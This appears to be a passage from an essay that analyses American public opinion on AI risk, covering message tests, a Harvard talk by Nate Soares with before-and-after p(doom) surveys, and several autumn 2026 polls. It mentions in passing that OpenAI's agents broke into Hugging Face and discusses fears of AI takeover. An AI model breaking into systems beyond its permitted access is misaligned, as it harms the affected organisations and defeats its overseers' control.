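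Trippenbach and colleagues explain the poor result for existential risk partly by saying that people avoid reminders of death. They admit that nobody has tested this explanation on AI. It also fits badly with the research on fear appeals, in which warnings about cancer worked better than most. More convincingly, they suggest that people respond best to dangers they can relate to their own experience. They use this to explain why *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, affected American opinion and policy. Its viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many remembered the Second World War.

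If that explanation is right, the ranking may already be out of date. Respondents chose between the messages nine months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Participants in Engagious's focus groups took the danger more seriously after hearing about the break-in.

Google searches offer some evidence about behaviour. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety released its one-sentence statement, signed by several hundred well-known people, but they stayed rare. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported on a teenager who had killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot. Those reports seem to have led more people to look for information about rules than the statement did. But someone worried about extinction may well search for "Hinton" instead, and searching takes much less effort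 than writing to a senator.

The campaigners hope that anger about jobs and children will produce laws that also help prevent a catastrophe, such as mandatory testing before release and independent audits, though they concede that politicians might stop at age limits for chatbots. This strategy gives them a reason to welcome a finding that messages about jobs and children do best. However, they say in a footnote that warnings of mortal danger brought them to the subject, so they are recommending against the kind of message that persuaded them.

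### An hour at Harvard

Nate Soares made his case to about 180 people at Harvard on 11 March 2026. He spoke for 13 minutes, talked with Greg Kestin for about 35, and took audience questions for another 13. Before and after the event, Kestin and Soares asked attendees to estimate the probability that AI causes human extinction or similar disempowerment, assuming that companies carry on "largely unimpeded".

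Kestin and Soares could match both answers for 89 people, whose average p(doom) rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. These averages are approximate because people chose one of seven ranges, such as 40–60%, and Kestin and Soares counted each range as its midpoint. Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same range twice, 29 moved up and six moved down.

The less people already knew about the subject, the more they moved:

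| How much they had heard before | People | Average change in p(doom) |
|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | −4 points |

These groups started with similar estimates, so a lower starting point doesn't explain why the newcomers' estimates rose more. The newcomers' confidence in their answers also rose the most. The fall among the experts comes from just two people.

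The audience was not representative of the general public. The typical AI researcher in AI Impacts' 2023 survey answered a similar question with 5%, a tenth of this audience's average before anyone spoke. Most people who spend an evening hearing about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are already interested in the subject. Of the 129 people who answered the first survey, 40 gave no second answer that could be matched to their first. If unconvinced people were more likely to leave early or skip the second survey, the reported average rise is too high.

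Kestin and Soares also had no control group of people who heard a different talk, and they asked for the second answer immediately. Some people may have given the answer they thought was expected, even anonymously, and nobody knows what the audience thought a month later. These limits and Soares's part in writing the paper don't make the result implausible, but it is evidence about only one evening.

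The audience also rated its agreement with the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Agreement rose from 93% to 96%, and strong agreement from 73% to 85%. In a national poll of 1,001 voters in July 2023, 70% agreed with the statement, while in a 2024 survey only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did. Even strong agreement doesn't show that people rank AI risk high among their concerns, because the statement describes it as one priority among others.

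### Why a sentence and an hour give different results

Talk of extinction looks ineffective in the Seismic test and fairly persuasive in the Harvard survey. Both results can be right because the researchers measured different outcomes. The Seismic respondents compared messages by how much each would move them to act, while the Harvard audience reported a belief. Someone could leave the lecture with a p(doom) of 70% and still find a message about their child's chatbot a better reason to sign a petition.

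The effect of a short message also depends on what the reader already believes. Anyone who has had a job can imagine losing it, so one sentence about jobs is enough. A sentence about extinction leaves the reader to work out how a computer program could kill everybody and why nobody would switch it off. Soares had time to explain, and Kestin raised the obvious objections. Trippenbach and colleagues kept all their messages to about the same length, which made the comparison fair but left no room for explanation, which extinction needs more than the other subjects do.

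Short texts about catastrophe can still change beliefs. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines did, and so did the arguments in AI Impacts' main poll, which raised p(doom) by 1.3 points on average. That is a fifth of the rise at Harvard, but a text can reach far more people. The 89 people at Harvard moved by a combined

$$89\times6.4\approx570\ \text{points},$$

and a paragraph worth 1.3 points would match that once about 440 people had read it. A local newspaper can manage that before breakfast. Whether many tiny shifts matter as much as a few large ones is another question, because someone who moves from 24% to 25% will hardly behave differently.

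The lecture worked best on people who had heard little or nothing about the subject, but they were the least likely to attend and made up only 18% of the matched audience. A speaker who wants to persuade newcomers would do better to ask for an hour where they already gather, such as at a union meeting or in a church hall.

### What Americans told pollsters in autumn 2026

Four national polls between mid-September and mid-October found that most Americans want more caution, though the polls differ on how much. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) covers a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September, with a margin of error of 2.5 points. Most respondents worried that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people will use the models to harm others. Respondents preferred slowing AI down, and very few wanted to stop it completely.

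At the end of the month, Quinnipiac's pollsters gave people four statements about what American AI companies should do. Thirty per cent chose to "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated", and another 47% chose to slow down. The 30% isn't directly comparable with the much lower support for stopping that CBS found, because the questions differ. Quinnipiac's respondents could choose a temporary stop that applied only to powerful systems, while stopping "completely", as CBS put it, would also rule out any cures that AI might help find. Presumably many people who would accept a temporary stop would reject a permanent one.

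*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC on 24–28 September. Of those polled, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States, and 8% too slowly. The margin of error was 2.9 points. Among Democrats, 76% said "too quickly", compared with 54% of Republicans.

About eight in ten of these respondents thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. It is easy to call a goal important in a poll, so the comparison with other goals is more revealing. Only about half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said it of competing with China, which is Donald Trump's main argument against slowing down.

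ABC's poll, with the Washington Post and Ipsos, is the latest of the four. The same story on a New Hampshire news site, The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, describes 2,545 adults interviewed on 9–13 October. A majority of 57% called AI bad for society. Two thirds, including 54% of Republicans, said the federal government wasn't doing enough to regulate it. When asked about particular dangers, they gave extinction the lowest figure:

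| Possible result of AI's growth | Share who see a "high risk" |
|---|---|
| AI hacks secure computer systems | 73% |
| Many jobs disappear | 65% |
| People can no longer make decisions without AI | 62% |
| Economic inequality increases | 54% |
| Humanity becomes extinct | 33% |

The third of adults who see a high risk of extinction is still a very large group. Hinton might not count among them, since his estimate is 10 to 20%.

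An AI takeover is the danger that sets Hinton's warnings apart, but most Americans don't put it first. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% said they worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% said they worried more about autonomous AI agents doing so. Hinton, too, says that misuse accounts for most of the risks.

Polls also show low trust in AI companies and political parties. Quinnipiac found that 74% have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. About half of ABC's respondents trusted neither party on AI, as did 39% of those in the AP-NORC poll. Voters who want AI controlled but trust neither party to do it have no obvious way to vote for that, which helps explain why such a common worry can have little political influence.

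People in other countries also worry about AI, though they seem less pessimistic about its effect on work. In a Seismic Foundation survey across the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs, 60% were concerned about its effect on relationships, and only 31% were confident that it will benefit humanity. But Trippenbach and colleagues also cite a 2025 Eurobarometer survey in which over 60% of Europeans viewed robots and AI at work positively, while 84% wanted them carefully managed. They point out that European workers generally have stronger legal protection than Americans, and if that explains the difference, American pessimism is partly about employers.

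### Whether the warnings caused this

Most Americans wanted AI to slow down by the autumn of 2026, but most had already wanted this before the summer, when events seemed to prove Hinton, Bengio and other scientists partly right. This makes it hard to credit the scientists for the public's view, even though they had spent three years warning about AI.

In May 2023, two weeks after Hinton left Google, 61% of Americans already believed AI could threaten civilisation, according to Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023). Two years later, AURN News' *Most Americans Say AI Is Advancing Too Quickly* (2025) reported an Axios Harris poll in which 77% of 2,123 adults wanted companies to "take AI creation slowly and get it right the first time". In February 2026, five months before the break-in at Hugging Face, 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew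 Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026).

Pew's 63% and AP-NORC's 64% look like a flat line, but Pew's figures include 16% who weren't sure. AP-NORC's three answers add up to 99%, so hardly anyone there escaped choosing. Among the people who gave Pew a definite answer, the share who said "too quickly" was

$$\frac{63}{63+19+2}=75\% .$$

The two polls show no sign of a surge between February and September. Opinion could have stayed level or even softened, depending on how the unsure people would have answered if pressed.

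Questions that pollsters repeat word for word are a better guide. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports Quinnipiac's March 2026 figures and their rise since April 2025. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) gives the trends on education and regulation. Gallup (2026) has tracked opinion since 2023 and breaks it down by age.

| Opinion | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
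| AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) |
| AI will do more harm than good in education | 54% (April 2025) | 64% (March 2026) |
| The government isn't doing enough to regulate AI | 69% (April 2025) | 74% (March 2026) |
| AI does more harm than good (ages 18 to 29 only) | 30% (2023), 27% (2024), 36% (2025) | 47% (2026) |

Opinion of AI's effect on daily life worsened by 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026. After the break-in, the pauses at OpenAI and Amodei's call to slow down, the figure moved from 55% to 53%, which is within normal polling noise. Most of what turned people against AI had therefore happened by the spring.

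This doesn't show that the warnings had no influence. The book by Yudkowsky and Soares and the superintelligence statement both came out in the year of the big rise. The question is also about daily life, and someone newly frightened of an AI takeover may still find a chatbot useful for recipes. Answers to a question about human survival might have changed over the summer, but Quinnipiac's September release gives no earlier figure for comparison. ABC found that 73% consider hacking a high risk. The summer's events seem likely to have raised that number, but it has no earlier figure for comparison either.

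Worry about jobs fits the dates at least as well as Hinton's warnings do. Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) reported that 53% of Americans in June 2026 feared AI could put them or someone in their household out of work. CBS found that people who expect AI to take jobs are also more pessimistic about it in other ways. Gallup's rise from 2025 to 2026 was largest among young adults, who are the people looking for their first jobs.

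ABC found that 66% of Americans oppose building new data centres in the country and 72% oppose one in their own community. The opponents include 58% of Republicans, whose president strongly supports data centres. Some of the opposition may come from fear of superintelligence, but people have long objected to large buildings near their homes.

Politicians may also be affecting opinion. In an Economist poll of 29 May to 1 June, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly, a gap of five points. In the AP-NORC poll four months later, the share was 12 points lower among Republicans and five points higher among Democrats, which widened the gap to 22 points. Trump had spent September rejecting calls to slow down. The two pollsters asked different questions, and CBS found in mid-September that views on AI didn't closely follow party. But if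 the change is real, Trump shifted his own voters' opinions more in one month than the scientists' warnings appear to have shifted the country's.

To separate these causes, researchers would have to follow the same people over time, record which warnings each had seen or heard, and compare those who had heard Hinton with similar people who hadn't. Until then, the fairest guess is that warnings added to a dislike of AI that grew mainly from things that affect people more directly.

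### "Slow down" as the simple request

In 2023, Hinton wished for a simple remedy to push. "Slow down" is a simple one, and most Americans seem to agree with it however pollsters word the question. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a December 2025 Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach over rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China.

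That result is hard to reconcile with the CBS poll, in which most people said that the United States must develop AI faster than China does. Fox's pollsters made voters choose between caution and the race, while CBS's respondents could ask for both, and many evidently did. The United States can slow down and stay ahead if China also slows down, or if the American lead is large enough to begin with. Otherwise, a government that slowed down would eventually disappoint many of the people who had told it to, so slowing down is probably less popular as a policy than polls suggest.

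Campaigners' polls show support for stronger measures. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found in October that nearly three quarters of American adults favoured slow, heavily regulated development. Just under two thirds supported an immediate pause until someone proves that advanced AI is safe. Most of them also expected companies to build superhuman AI anyway, so many must support a pause without expecting one.

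In September 2026 the progressive polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman. The bill would ban superintelligence and halt advanced AI development until a federal regulator exists. Common Dreams reports that over two thirds agreed with it. Sanders and Casar had announced the bill only the week before, so most respondents were probably judging the pollster's description of it. Support for a bill usually falls once voters have also heard from its opponents.

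Support is even higher for safety standards. Quinnipiac found that 86% of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and only 9% were against. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that voters chose mandatory safety and security standards over every alternative offered. The institute campaigns for such rules, but Quinnipiac doesn't, and Quinnipiac's question mentions a drawback.

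Quinnipiac's question presents delay as acceptable for the sake of safety, not as the goal. That is closer to Hinton's drug-style regulator than to the six-month pause. It also gives companies something definite to do, and the delay lasts only until a model meets the standard. But the question leaves the standards undefined, and defining them is the hard part. The wording would fit a test that every model passes or one that none can pass, and 86% of Americans can't all have had the same test in mind.

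None of these polls measures how many people would act on their views. Some do act, such as the protesters who marched on 21 March 2026 from OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco to the office of xAI, Elon Musk's company, to call for a pause. For most people, though, the nearest part of the AI industry is a planned data centre. Someone who opposes it can go to a council meeting and ask a named official to refuse permission. That might slow AI development a little, even if the person objects because of their electricity bill.
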